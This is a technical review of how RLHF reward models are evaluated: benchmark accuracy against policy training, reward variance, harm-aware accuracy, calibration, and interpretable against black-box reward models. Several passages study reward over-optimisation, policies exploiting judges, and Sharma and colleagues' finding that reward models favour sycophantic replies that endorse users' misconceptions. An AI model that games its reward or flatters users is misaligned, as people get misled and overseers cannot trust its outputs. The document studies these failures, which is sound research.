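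Two benchmark teams have also checked their scores by training or steering policies. The PPE team used different reward models to train versions of the same chatbot, put these versions on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 human votes. Of the measures based on human preference data, pairwise accuracy best predicted those votes, ahead of measures of whether the reward model ranks whole chatbots in the same order as voters do.

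Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-n results well but PPO results less well. PPO results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of language models. When they came from different families, a high benchmark score did not ensure that the reward model would train the policy well.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differ in ways that affect the correlation. One difference is how they use the scores. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged and depends only on the order of the scores, which accuracy measures. PPO also responds to the size of the differences between scores, and as it updates the policy, it changes the responses the reward model scores next.

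The correlation also depends on which reward models are compared. Wen and colleagues deliberately damaged theirs by different amounts, which raises the correlation, just as the three flipped-label models do in Malik and colleagues' set. A developer usually has to choose among sound models that differ less.

Flipped labels are also an unusually simple kind of fault. Wen and colleagues' ten models shared a starting model and a set of prompts, so any bias toward long answers that came from the starting model was present in both the "truth" and the copies, and the experiment could not count it as an error. Two reward models from different companies may have the same accuracy but different biases that human voters may notice. The PPE result is valuable because people judged its policies, although it covers only one chatbot and the preferences of one website's visitors.

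### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, repeatedly sample responses from the policy. They raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lower the probability of those that score below it. In the simplest case, where the policy has a separate adjustable weight for every possible response, the push on a response is

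probability of the response × (its score − the average score).

If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, each training step changes the policy only slightly. Razin and colleagues measure the spread in scores with the reward variance, which is the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's average score. This equals half the average squared margin between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy.

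Suppose there are four possible responses and two reward models that both rank them perfectly. From worst to best, Model A scores them 0, 0.98, 0.99 and 1, and Model B scores them 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The policy never writes the worst response and is equally likely to write each of the other three.

| | Average score | Reward variance | Push on the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.99 | 0.000067 | 0.0033 |
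| Model B | 0.60 | 0.107 | 0.133 |

Both models have an accuracy of 100%, but model B's training signal towards the best response is 40 times as strong. With small training steps and no penalty, a policy trained with model A goes through the same changes as one trained with model B, but takes 40 times as long. Nearly all of model A's reward range separates the worst response from the rest, and that distinction doesn't help train this policy.

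A less accurate model can do better than model A. Suppose model B's scores are the true qualities, and model C gives scores of 0, 0.6, 0.2 and 1. Model C gets one of the six pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 83%. But at the start of training it raises true quality 20 times as fast as model A, because it still strongly favours the best response.

Small pushes at the start would matter little if they quickly grew. Razin and colleagues proved that they do not. When the reward variance is low, the rate at which the push can change is low too, so the policy stays in the flat region for a long time. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

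(reward variance)^(−1/3).

In the example, model A's variance is 1,600 times lower than model B's, so its guaranteed minimum training time is about 12 times longer. Its actual training time is 40 times longer, well above that minimum. The result applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own scores, and it holds for language models in general. The proof that an inaccurate reward model can train a policy faster than a perfect one uses the simpler policy with a separate weight for each response. All the proofs assume exact calculations, whereas real training uses samples.

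Multiplying all the scores by 40 would speed up training with model A, so comparisons of reward variance need a common scale. Razin and colleagues normalised the scores in their experiments for this reason. The result also depends on which responses are used for scaling. Over all four responses, model A has the higher variance, 0.184 against 0.148, so scaling on a general set of responses would not fix the problem for this policy.

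The same numbers show why no reward model is best for training every policy. If another policy wrote all four responses equally often, training it with model A would strongly push it away from the worst one. A general benchmark cannot detect this because it doesn't involve the policy being trained. This may partly explain why PPO results in the RewardBench 2 experiments depended on the model family, although those experiments don't isolate the cause.

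In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that reward variance affected real training as the theory predicts. In some cases, a policy improved more when trained on an imperfect reward model with higher variance than when trained on the ground-truth reward. Low variance is not a fault if people are almost indifferent between a policy's likely responses, because small margins are then correct and slow training loses little.

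### Errors that help

Some wrong scores can even speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort a reward model's errors by their effect on true quality during policy-gradient training:

- **Harmful errors** give a bad response too high a score. If it scores above the best response, the policy may learn to produce it. Even a middling score can hold the policy back for a long time.
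- **Benign errors** have almost no effect. They involve responses that the policy hardly ever writes, or that score below the policy's average and therefore lose probability anyway.
- **Beneficial errors** give a mediocre response too low a score, so that the policy does not settle for it.

The last kind is the least intuitive. Take true qualities of 1 for the best response, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest, as in one of the team's simulations. Suppose also that the policy writes the best response 1% of the time, the mediocre one 30% and bad ones 69%. Its average quality is then

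0.01 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.8 − 0.69 × 1 = −0.44.

If the scores are exactly right, the push on the best response is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, while the push on the mediocre one is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372. The mediocre response gains about 26 times as fast because the policy produces it much more often. Soon the policy produces little else, and by then the best response is too rare to get much of a push.

Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, so the average falls to −0.98. The best response gets a push of 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020, and the mediocre one gets a slight push downwards. Training then moves directly toward the best response. Shang and colleagues proved that the time this saves can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. The proof covers a simple policy with one prompt and treats the responses as unrelated. When the mediocre and best responses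 are similar, learning one can help the policy learn the other, so the error may not help.

The team also saw the effect in a task with two written constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only responses that met both could teach the policy both. In some cases, though, the policy learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and failed without it.

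On this basis, Shang and colleagues proposed harm-aware accuracy. For a pair of responses, it replaces the usual condition with

r(rejected) < max( r(chosen), average score of the policy's own responses ).

A wrong ranking counts as correct if the rejected response scores below the policy's average, because training would not reinforce that response. If there are several rejected responses, the highest-scoring one must be below the average.

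In the earlier example of five comparisons, the reward model got two wrong, giving the rejected response 1.0 for the birthday message and 3.0 for the drug dose. If the policy's own responses average 1.5 on both prompts, only the drug-dose error still counts, because its rejected response scored above that average. Harm-aware accuracy is therefore 80%, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 60%.

Harm-aware accuracy is never lower than ordinary accuracy. If the test responses are all much worse than the policy's own, nearly all of them will score below the policy's average, and even a poor reward model will get close to 100%. The measure is therefore informative only when the test responses are about as good as the policy's. It also requires sampling from the policy, which takes little compute compared with a training run.

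To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained each of four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families three times with each of 13 reward models, 156 runs in total. They used ArmoRM as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not help consistently.

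However, every rank correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative, whereas Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 for PPO. The 13 reward models covered a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, so a narrow range of quality can't fully explain the weak correlations. The models came from different developers, so they probably differed in their biases and in the spacing of their scores as well as in accuracy.

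Sampling error is also large with so few reward models. With 13 of them, the correlation for a single policy would have to exceed about 0.56 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The study is strong evidence against relying on accuracy to choose among real reward models, but it can't show exactly how weak the relationship is. Results were similar when GPT judged the policies or when a different reward model served as the ground truth.

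### What pairwise error guarantees for best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling doesn't depend on the spacing of scores, but high accuracy still isn't enough to ensure good results, because a larger n makes it more likely that the samples include one of the rare responses the reward model wrongly scores highly. Suppose one response in 1,000 is the worst possible answer, and a reward model gives it the highest score but ranks all other responses perfectly. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such a response, so accuracy is about 99.8%.

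The table shows how often best-of-n picks the flawed response, and how often its choice beats a fresh response from the same policy.

| n | Picks the flawed response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 80% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 93% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |

The win rate rises and then collapses, even though the reward model would rank first on any benchmark. This is a small-scale example of over-optimisation. A test set of 1,000 random pairs would contain about two examples of the flaw.

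Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, worked out what a low pairwise error can guarantee in general. Let ε be the share of pairs from the policy that the reward model ranks wrongly, with half an error for a mismatched tie. Compared with any better policy that a developer would like to match, best-of-n loses at most a constant times

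n × ε × log(1/ε) + a coverage term

in win rate. The first part grows with n, because more candidates mean more chances to pick a response that the reward model misjudges. The coverage term shrinks as n grows. It reflects how much of the better policy's output is too rare to find among about n samples. In the example, ε is about 0.002, so at n = 1,000 the first part alone is far above 1. No win rate can fall by that much, so the guarantee has become empty.

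The two parts change in opposite directions as n grows, so each pairing of reward model and policy has a best value of n. Sriraman and Block proved that, with n well chosen, no other method that uses the same samples and scores can offer a much better guarantee on win rate. They also propose picking at random from the top-scoring fraction of the samples. If that fraction is 1%, the flawed response would come up about 10% of the time with either 1,000 or 10,000 samples. With 10,000 samples, ordinary best-of-n would almost always choose it.

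Even this limited guarantee no longer holds if the goal is average quality instead of win rate. Average quality depends on how much better the chosen response is, while win rate counts only whether it is better. If the flawed answer in the example were a million times more damaging, the accuracy and the win rate would not change, but the average loss would be a million times larger. Sriraman and Block proved that when true quality has no upper limit, pairwise error and coverage together cannot bound the loss in average quality for any method of choosing among samples. A developer who worries about rare but disastrous responses needs to test for them directly, since random pairs will hardly ever include them.

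### Calibration

Accuracy doesn't measure how confident a reward model is in its choices. Calibration measures how well that confidence matches accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, choices made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, the evaluator groups choices by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model is right on 80% of the choices it makes with 90% confidence, that group has a gap of 10 percentage points.

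Peng and colleagues tested calibration on RM-Bench. They converted each margin into a confidence with the formula σ(a × margin + b), fitted a and b on half of the data, and measured the calibration error on the other half. The error was 2.76% for WildReward and 8.81% for ArmoRM. Accuracy also rose with the margin, reaching 87% on the pairs with a margin above 0.2, which were about half of the total. Overall accuracy was 77% or 78%, so accuracy on the remaining pairs must have been at most about 70%. A developer could send those pairs to a person or a stronger model.

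WildReward was better calibrated than ArmoRM and also trained a better policy, but the experiment doesn't show that calibration was the reason. The DPO training used only the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses. Rescaling the scores without changing their order would have produced the same training pairs, however badly it distorted the reward model's confidence.

Calibration should matter more when the scores enter the training calculation. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested this in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* with a judge that outputs the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They compared it with a second judge, built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model, that takes its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-word predictions. They calibrated both judges in the same way on 1,024 labelled answers from other models. Agnihotri and Kapoor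 work for FuturixAI, which built the first judge.

Qwen3-1.7B was trained with each judge, and the rewards were checked against the answer key throughout. Over 25,600 answers generated as the policy changed, the calibration error was 7.4% for the company's judge and 14.1% for the ordinary one. The company's judge gave rewards 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy. This gap did not widen during training, so the policy had not learned to exploit the judge.

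| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random rewards | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge did about as well as the answer key. It beat the ordinary judge by 1.3 points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.5 to 3.1, and each judge had only one training run. Halving the calibration error therefore did not clearly improve the policy. One reason is that the training method compares eight answers to the same problem and rewards each for how far it scores above their average. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so better scores could do little to improve the policy.

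Agnihotri and Kapoor also found that calibration can fail when the problems change. On a set of hard problems, the judge gave the policy's answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Training on those problems with the judge still raised the policy's score on MATH500 from 72.2% to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% after training with the answer key. The judge still ranked right answers above wrong ones well, but its average reward was 0.73 for right answers and 0.41 for wrong ones, a much smaller gap than the answer key's 1 and 0.

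A judge can also have a low calibration error without being useful. On a test where 75% of answers are correct, a judge that gives every answer a 75% chance of being correct has no calibration error, but it cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The Brier score avoids this problem because it penalises vague predictions as well as overconfident ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. On single answers from PPE, after calibration with 100 labels, the company's judge had a Brier score of 0.184 and a Skywork reward model had 0.217. On RM-Bench's pairs, the Skywork model did better, with 0.079 against 0.160. It had learned from preference pairs, so it was better at choosing between two answers than at judging whether one answer was correct.

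## Setting up a fair comparison of interpretable and black-box models

None of the measures covered so far show why a reward model prefers one response to another. Developers who want to know can either build a model whose scoring a person can follow or train a black-box model and try to explain it afterwards.

Anyone can use arithmetic to check an interpretable model's explanation of a score. If the score is 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × clarity, an answer rated 4 for correctness and 2 for clarity scores 3.4. The formula accounts for the whole score, so anything else can affect it only through those two ratings.

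An explanation added afterwards is a hypothesis about the network. For example, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) explains reward models with SHAP and LIME, two standard tools that alter parts of the input to estimate how much each part contributed to the output. The results suggested that the models gave higher scores to supportive language and advice on reducing harm, and didn't simply react to keywords. A reader can't confirm this by arithmetic, because the model's calculation involves hundreds of millions of numbers. They can only test it by changing some answers and seeing whether the scores move as the explanation predicts.

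### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and assigns a reward that depends on the results. Much of the research on tree-based reward models uses simulated agents, so each comparison is between two stretches of behaviour instead of two texts.

In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) tested decision trees as reward models on three flying tasks. For each task, a program used the true reward to label 1,000 comparisons. The trees had about 20 endpoints, or leaves, few enough to inspect. One tree gave too much reward when the agent was far from the aircraft it was supposed to follow, and the researchers traced this to a single moment in one otherwise good flight.

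Agents that used the trees flew slightly worse than agents that used neural networks. On a scale where 0 matches an agent with the true reward and 1 matches random behaviour, the median result was between 0.04 and 0.12 for trees and between −0.03 and 0.01 for networks. On two tasks, the trees predicted the comparisons more accurately than the networks but didn't produce better agents. However, both models had trained on those comparisons, and the method grows each tree to make as few errors on them as possible, so the trees might not have been more accurate on new comparisons.

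*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) measured accuracy on held-out comparisons. The agent crosses a grid of handwritten digits and earns the value of each digit it visits. The reward models had to learn these values from pairs of paths labeled to show which was better. A tree could give the reward from its most likely leaf or average the rewards from all its leaves.

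| Reward model | Accuracy, digits 0–3 | Accuracy, digits 0–9 | Policy's return, digits 0–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, one leaf | 94.1% | 81.8% | 92.9% |
| Tree, average of leaves | 96.5% | 90.8% | 97.3% |
| Neural network | 99.2% | 92.4% | 97.7% |

The last column shows how much of the best possible return the trained policy earned. Only the one-leaf version lets a reader trace a reward to a few questions, and with ten digits it is 10.6 points less accurate than the network. Even that tree has 15 questions, each using all 784 pixels of an image, and Kalra and Brown found it hard to interpret. The comparison is slightly uneven because the network had layers designed for images and the trees did not.

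Min Li (2025) built a decision tree for text. A network with 27 billion parameters rates each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The tree then applies at most three tests to the differences between the ratings to predict which response people prefer. Anyone can follow the tree, but most of the judgement still happens inside a black box, because the first test uses the difference in helpfulness and the network's helpfulness ratings come without an explanation.

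This model scored 95.4% on RewardBench, compared with 94.3% for the black-box model it was built on. The new model also had extra training on ratings and preferences from HelpSteer2, so the higher score doesn't show that the tree improved accuracy.

### Probing a trained model

Probing is a way to look for information inside a trained reward model. The model turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer combines them into a score. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept each reward model fixed and trained a simple classifier to predict a quality of the response, such as whether it was harmful, from the representation. Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers harmlessness and the five qualities that Li's network rates.

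No model did best on every quality. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B got 90.9% on harmlessness and 72.6% on correctness, while RM-Mistral-7B got 67.3% and 74.5%. These figures should be compared with a baseline, because one label may be much more common than the other. Five models from several families all got 90.9% on complexity, probably because their classifiers gave nearly every response the same label.

Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons, then used each one to train a policy. For each quality, the correlation between the probe's accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. The reward models differed mainly in how much training data they had, and more data could improve both measures, so the correlation may be weaker among finished models from different developers.

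A successful probe shows that the representation contains some information, but not that the score depends on it, because the probe and the reward model's last layer can weight the same numbers differently. For example, a reward model could represent the length of a response but give it no weight in the score.

Probing can still be useful without settling that question. In another experiment, Huo and colleagues skipped training examples whose representations were far from the typical ones for all six qualities. The resulting policy had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they skipped the same number of examples at random. This suggests that scores are less reliable for unusual representations, although each win rate comes from a single training run.

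### What to keep the same

To measure how much accuracy a reward model loses by being interpretable, a researcher has to keep everything else as similar as possible. Both models should learn from the same comparisons and start from the same language model. If the interpretable model also learns from ratings, as Li's does, the black-box model should learn from them too. Larger reward models tend to be more accurate, as in the 2020 summarisation study, so starting the interpretable model from a larger language model could easily hide the accuracy lost by using a simpler formula.

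Both models also need equal tuning. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings for a new method and only one for the baseline. If the settings' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 2.5 percentage points above its true accuracy on 1,000 validation pairs. The effect would be smaller in practice because different settings tend to fail on the same pairs. The remedy is to try the same number of settings for each model, choose among them on validation pairs, and save the test pairs for the final comparison.

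The comparison must also use the same test pairs and the same rule for ties for both models. The tie rule matters because a tree with few leaves often gives two responses the same score.

Finally, the comparison should include a rule that always picks the longer response. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examined 14 common preference datasets and found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones. In the data for *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the chosen response was longer in 58% of pairs. A model that is right on 85% of those pairs and 45% of the rest would have an overall accuracy of

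0.58 × 85% + 0.42 × 45% = 68%,

even though it does worse than chance when the better answer is shorter. That paper therefore reports accuracy separately for the two groups, which is a sensible addition to any comparison.

### The share of signal recovered

A gap of 4 points matters more when the black-box model is at 60% than when it is at 90%. One way to take this into account is to calculate how much of the black-box model's improvement over guessing the interpretable model keeps:

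share of signal recovered = (accuracy of the interpretable model − 50%) / (accuracy of the black-box model − 50%).

If the interpretable model scores 71% and the black-box model 75%, the interpretable model achieves 21/25, or 84%, of the black-box model's improvement over 50% chance accuracy. In the ten-digit experiment, the one-leaf tree recovers 75% of the network's signal and the averaged tree recovers 96%.

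Random labelling mistakes don't change the share. If a fraction e of the labels flip at random, each model's lead over 50% shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. With 10% of labels flipped, the two accuracies fall from 71% and 75% to 66.8% and 70%. The gap narrows from 4 points to 3.2, but the share is still 84% (16.8/20). This makes the share easier to compare across test sets with different label ceilings, as long as the mistakes are unrelated to the responses.

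A very crude rule can still produce a high share. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the longer response was chosen in three datasets and trained a reward model on each dataset. The last column below applies the formula to their results.

| Dataset | Longer response | Reward model | Share recovered by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human labels | 55.7% | 61.5% | 50% |
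| Stack Exchange, upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | 48% |
| RLCD, machine-made labels | 63.1% | 80% | 44% |

These reward models are old, but an interpretable model that recovered half of their signal might have learned little besides length.

The share also depends on which black-box model the interpretable model is compared with. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ratio based on AUC, a ranking measure for which guessing also gives 50%. Its interpretable features recovered 84% of the signal in the text embeddings they came from (numerical summaries of the responses), but only 67% of the signal in a trained reward model.

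### Testing the gap on the same pairs

When both models judge the same pairs, the pairs on which they are both right or both wrong don't affect the gap. Suppose a test has 1,000 comparisons:

| | Interpretable model right | Interpretable model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box model right | 650 | 100 |
| Black-box model wrong | 60 | 190 |

The black-box model scores 75% and the interpretable model 71%, so the gap is (100 − 60) / 1,000, or 4 points. Its standard error is

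√( 100 + 60 − (100 − 60)² / 1,000 ) / 1,000 = 1.26 points,

which gives a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 6.5 points. The black-box model is very probably more accurate on pairs of this kind, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. If its accuracy is taken as exactly 75%, the share recovered could be anywhere from about 74% to 94%.

Treating the two scores as if they came from separate test sets would give a wider interval, from 0.1 to 7.9 points. Pairing narrows the interval here because the models usually agree. If each model were right where the other was wrong on many more pairs, say 240 and 200, the gap would still be 4 points, but the interval would run from −0.1 to 8.1.

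Like the interval for a single accuracy score, the interval for the gap can be too narrow when pairs share a prompt or labeller. A researcher can correct for this by repeatedly resampling whole groups of pairs that share a prompt or labeller and recalculating the gap each time. The interval also doesn't include variation between training runs, so researchers should train both models several times.

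### What accuracy doesn't settle

An accurate model can come with a false explanation. To test whether a stated reason affects the score, a researcher can change that feature of a response and score it again. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *RewardExplainer* with reasons that language models proposed for a reward model's preferences, such as breaking a process into ordered steps. Another language model added the feature to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. A reason passed if adding the feature raised the score and removing it lowered the score.

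Across three reward models, GPT-4o's reasons passed 35% to 38% of the time. He and colleagues also trained smaller models on the results of such tests, and those models' reasons passed 38% to 48% of the time. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, 25% would pass by chance. Some good reasons may have failed because the edits were clumsy, but the pass rates are still low. Yet GPT-4o's reasons predicted which response the reward model preferred with 75% to 79% accuracy, so an explanation can predict a preference without identifying its cause.

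A readable formula passes this test automatically if the researcher changes one of its criterion scores. A more demanding test is to change the text, for example by adding a false claim, and check whether the correctness score falls while unrelated scores stay about the same.

Explanations should also be stable when the model is refitted on a different sample of comparisons. If helpfulness and correctness nearly always rise together, weights of 0.7 and 0.1 may give almost the same accuracy as weights of 0.1 and 0.7, but readers would infer quite different priorities from them. Li refitted each tree on 100 resampled datasets and averaged the importance of each quality. The average is steadier than any single tree's result, but readers also need to know how much the trees differed.

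A comparison can also test whether people can use an explanation to find faults. Kalra and Brown trained a tree on a task where an agent must balance a pole on a cart while keeping the cart within a stretch of track. The tree mostly checked the pole's angle, and none of its checks captured the limit on the cart's position. When the cart started in its usual position, policies trained with the one-leaf tree earned the maximum 200 points. When it started near the edge, they averaged 8, compared with 172 for policies trained with the true reward. A neural network had the same fault, but finding it required training a policy.

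The researchers knew the true reward, however, so they knew what to look for. A stronger test would give participants reward models with hidden faults, show explanations to only half of the participants, and compare how many faults each group found in the same time.

He and colleagues used their explanations to identify six suspected biases in RM-Mistral-7B, including padding and overly confident wording. Training against these biases raised its accuracy on a test of reward-model exploits from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't require the explanations.

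### When lower accuracy is acceptable

Bewley and colleagues argue that practical applications may accept some loss of performance in exchange for interpretability. A developer who can spot a fault by reading the reward model avoids a failed training run. The policy's return may also drop less than the accuracy gap suggests. With ten digits, the one-leaf tree was 10.6 points less accurate than the network, but its policy's return, as a percentage of the best possible, was only 4.8 points lower.

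Some of a black-box model's advantage may also come from biases the developer would want to remove, such as a bias toward length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their training data by length, accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points on all three datasets. Balancing also discarded some comparisons, so length bias may not account for the whole drop.

The strongest evidence against accepting lower accuracy comes from harder tasks. Kalra and Brown trained policies to play two Atari games and compared their typical scores, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the results. Policies trained with one-leaf trees scored at most 17 on Breakout and 64 on Beam Rider, while those trained with a neural network scored 49 and 255. A simple formula may leave out something important, and training can then push the policy to neglect it. A readable formula can also give false confidence if nobody has tested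 the network that produces its criterion scores.

A developer can also keep the black-box model for training and use the interpretable one to check it. In the example of 1,000 comparisons, the models disagree on 160 pairs. Reading those pairs could show whether the black-box model's extra correct answers come from better judgement or from a bias it shares with the labellers.

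## Comparing models built on named criteria

The most direct way to build an interpretable reward model is to write down the criteria first, rate each response on them, and combine the ratings with a formula. The preference comparisons are then used only to set the formula's weights.

In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) chose 13 criteria, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and readability. A language model rated every response on each criterion from 1 to 10. The researchers converted the ratings to standard deviations above or below the training average and added the response's length as a fourteenth input. They then used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted people's choices. This is still a Bradley–Terry model, but its score is a weighted sum of the 14 inputs.

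In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for some history of the Mona Lisa. Answer 1 says the painting is in the Louvre and attributes it to Leonardo da Vinci. Answer 2 says "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" painted it in the late 18th century. The table uses the published weights and GPT-3.5's ratings for three of the criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Adds to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
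| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.909 | 0.859 | 0.258 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 1.901 | 1.901 | 0 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.187 | 1.690 | 0.278 | 0.264 |

On these criteria alone, Answer 1 scores 1.232 and Answer 2 scores 0.710. The margin of 0.522 gives a 63% chance that a labeller prefers Answer 1. Helpfulness and accuracy each account for about half of the margin. Detail makes no difference because both answers have the same rating for it.

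The table also shows that GPT-3.5 rated Answer 2's accuracy above the training average, even though the answer names the wrong painter and the wrong century. The error is in the rating, not the formula. A reader can find the bad rating in seconds, but finding out why GPT-3.5 gave it is harder.

### Compositional models against a black box

For comparison, Go and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the same data, which consisted of 20,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data and 20,000 from SHP, a collection of replies to online posts. They started from Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter language model that also supplied the ratings for one version of the compositional model. That version and the ordinary reward model therefore shared both a base model and data, which is rare in this literature.

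The paper doesn't report pairwise accuracy on held-out human choices. Instead, it used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, then had Claude 2 compare that response with a random one from the same 16.

| Reward model | Win rate, Anthropic data | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Black box, Flan-T5 | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |

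With Flan-T5, the compositional model has a clear lead on Anthropic's data. On SHP, it leads by 1.6 points with standard errors of about 4, so there may be no difference. The GPT-3.5 version does even better, but it uses a stronger language model and its result comes from a single run.

In an ablation in the appendix, Flan-T5 rated responses on helpfulness alone, and the win rate was 70.7%. About three-quarters of the lead over the black box in the first column therefore came from asking a language model for a rating. Splitting quality into more criteria added only 3.5 points, about one standard error. Go and colleagues suspect that their dataset was too small to train the black box well. An existing black-box model trained on much more data won 82.9% of the time.

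The small number of weights seems to make the compositional models more consistent. Two copies trained on separate halves of the data gave similar scores even to responses picked from 256 candidates, whereas the scores of two black-box copies diverged. A few hundred comparisons were enough to achieve this consistency. The compositional models also stayed closer to reward models trained on larger datasets, which is indirect evidence that they generalise better.

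In a best-of-n test of over-optimisation, with an existing reward model as the ground truth, the researchers checked whether the true score rose with each model's own score as n increased. For the black-box model, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.665 on Anthropic's data and 0.057 on SHP. For the Flan-T5 compositional model, it was 0.926 and 0.928. The GPT-3.5 version scored higher, but it was tested only up to n = 16, where over-optimisation has hardly begun. The difference on SHP is large enough to take seriously, although rank correlation ignores the size of any decline.

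The weights are less dependable. With GPT-3.5's ratings, helpfulness has the largest weight, at 0.246, and readability has a weight of 0.184. With Flan-T5's ratings of the same data, helpfulness drops to 0.037 and readability to −0.120, which, taken alone, might suggest that labellers dislike readable answers. The weights are unstable because most of the ratings are correlated.

### What Anthropic's labellers rewarded

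A similar regression can show what a policy would learn from a set of labels. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether human labels encourage sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. They sampled 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had Claude 2 suggest criteria and merged those that overlapped. The appendix lists 24 criteria and the main text counts 23, probably because the main text treats two kinds of agreement with the user as one.

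For each criterion, GPT-4 compared the two responses and scored the pair +1 or −1 depending on which had more of the quality, or 0 if they were about equal. The regression then predicted the labeller's choice from the weighted sum of these scores, with a prior that pulled every weight towards zero.

The model built on two dozen readable criteria had an accuracy of 71.3% on 1,000 held-out comparisons. Sharma and colleagues compare this with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data. By that comparison, the criteria-based model achieves 97% of the larger model's improvement over the 50% accuracy expected by chance, although sampling error alone could put the figure anywhere from 84% to over 100%.

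This comparison is looser than the one with Flan-T5. The 72% comes from an earlier paper, which may have used different test pairs. GPT-4 was also a newer and stronger model than the black box, and it saw the two responses side by side. A reward model trained on top of GPT-4 would be the right baseline for the regression, and it might have scored well above 72%. Still, the result shows that most of what a good 2022 reward model had learned from these labels can be put into words.

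No single criterion moved the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 points, from 50% to 56%. That corresponds to a weight of log(0.56 / 0.44) = 0.24. The weights add up, so a response that leads on five such criteria has a margin of 1.2 and a 77% chance of being chosen.

Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest criteria. It remained so when the researchers refitted the model six times, each time leaving out a different sixth of the data, and when they removed other criteria one at a time. In some of these runs, an authoritative tone had a larger weight. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win.

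A positive weight on agreement doesn't prove flattery, though. GPT-4 was instructed to judge which response agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". A meatless recipe for a vegetarian agrees with the user's preferences, and labellers are right to like it.

Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test with 266 common misconceptions. A user states the misconception, and a sycophantic reply argues persuasively that the user is right. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored this reply above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher in 45% of cases. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These labellers had no stake in the user's belief,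 so part of the problem is that sycophantic replies persuaded them too.

### ArmoRM and weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights are a poor fit for a chatbot that gets both mathematics problems and requests for weapons. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM to change the weights with the prompt. It has three parts:

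- **Ratings.** A language model with 8 billion parameters turns the prompt and response into a representation, and a linear layer predicts 19 ratings from it, such as correctness, honesty and code style. The ratings come from eight datasets, some labelled by people and some by GPT-4.
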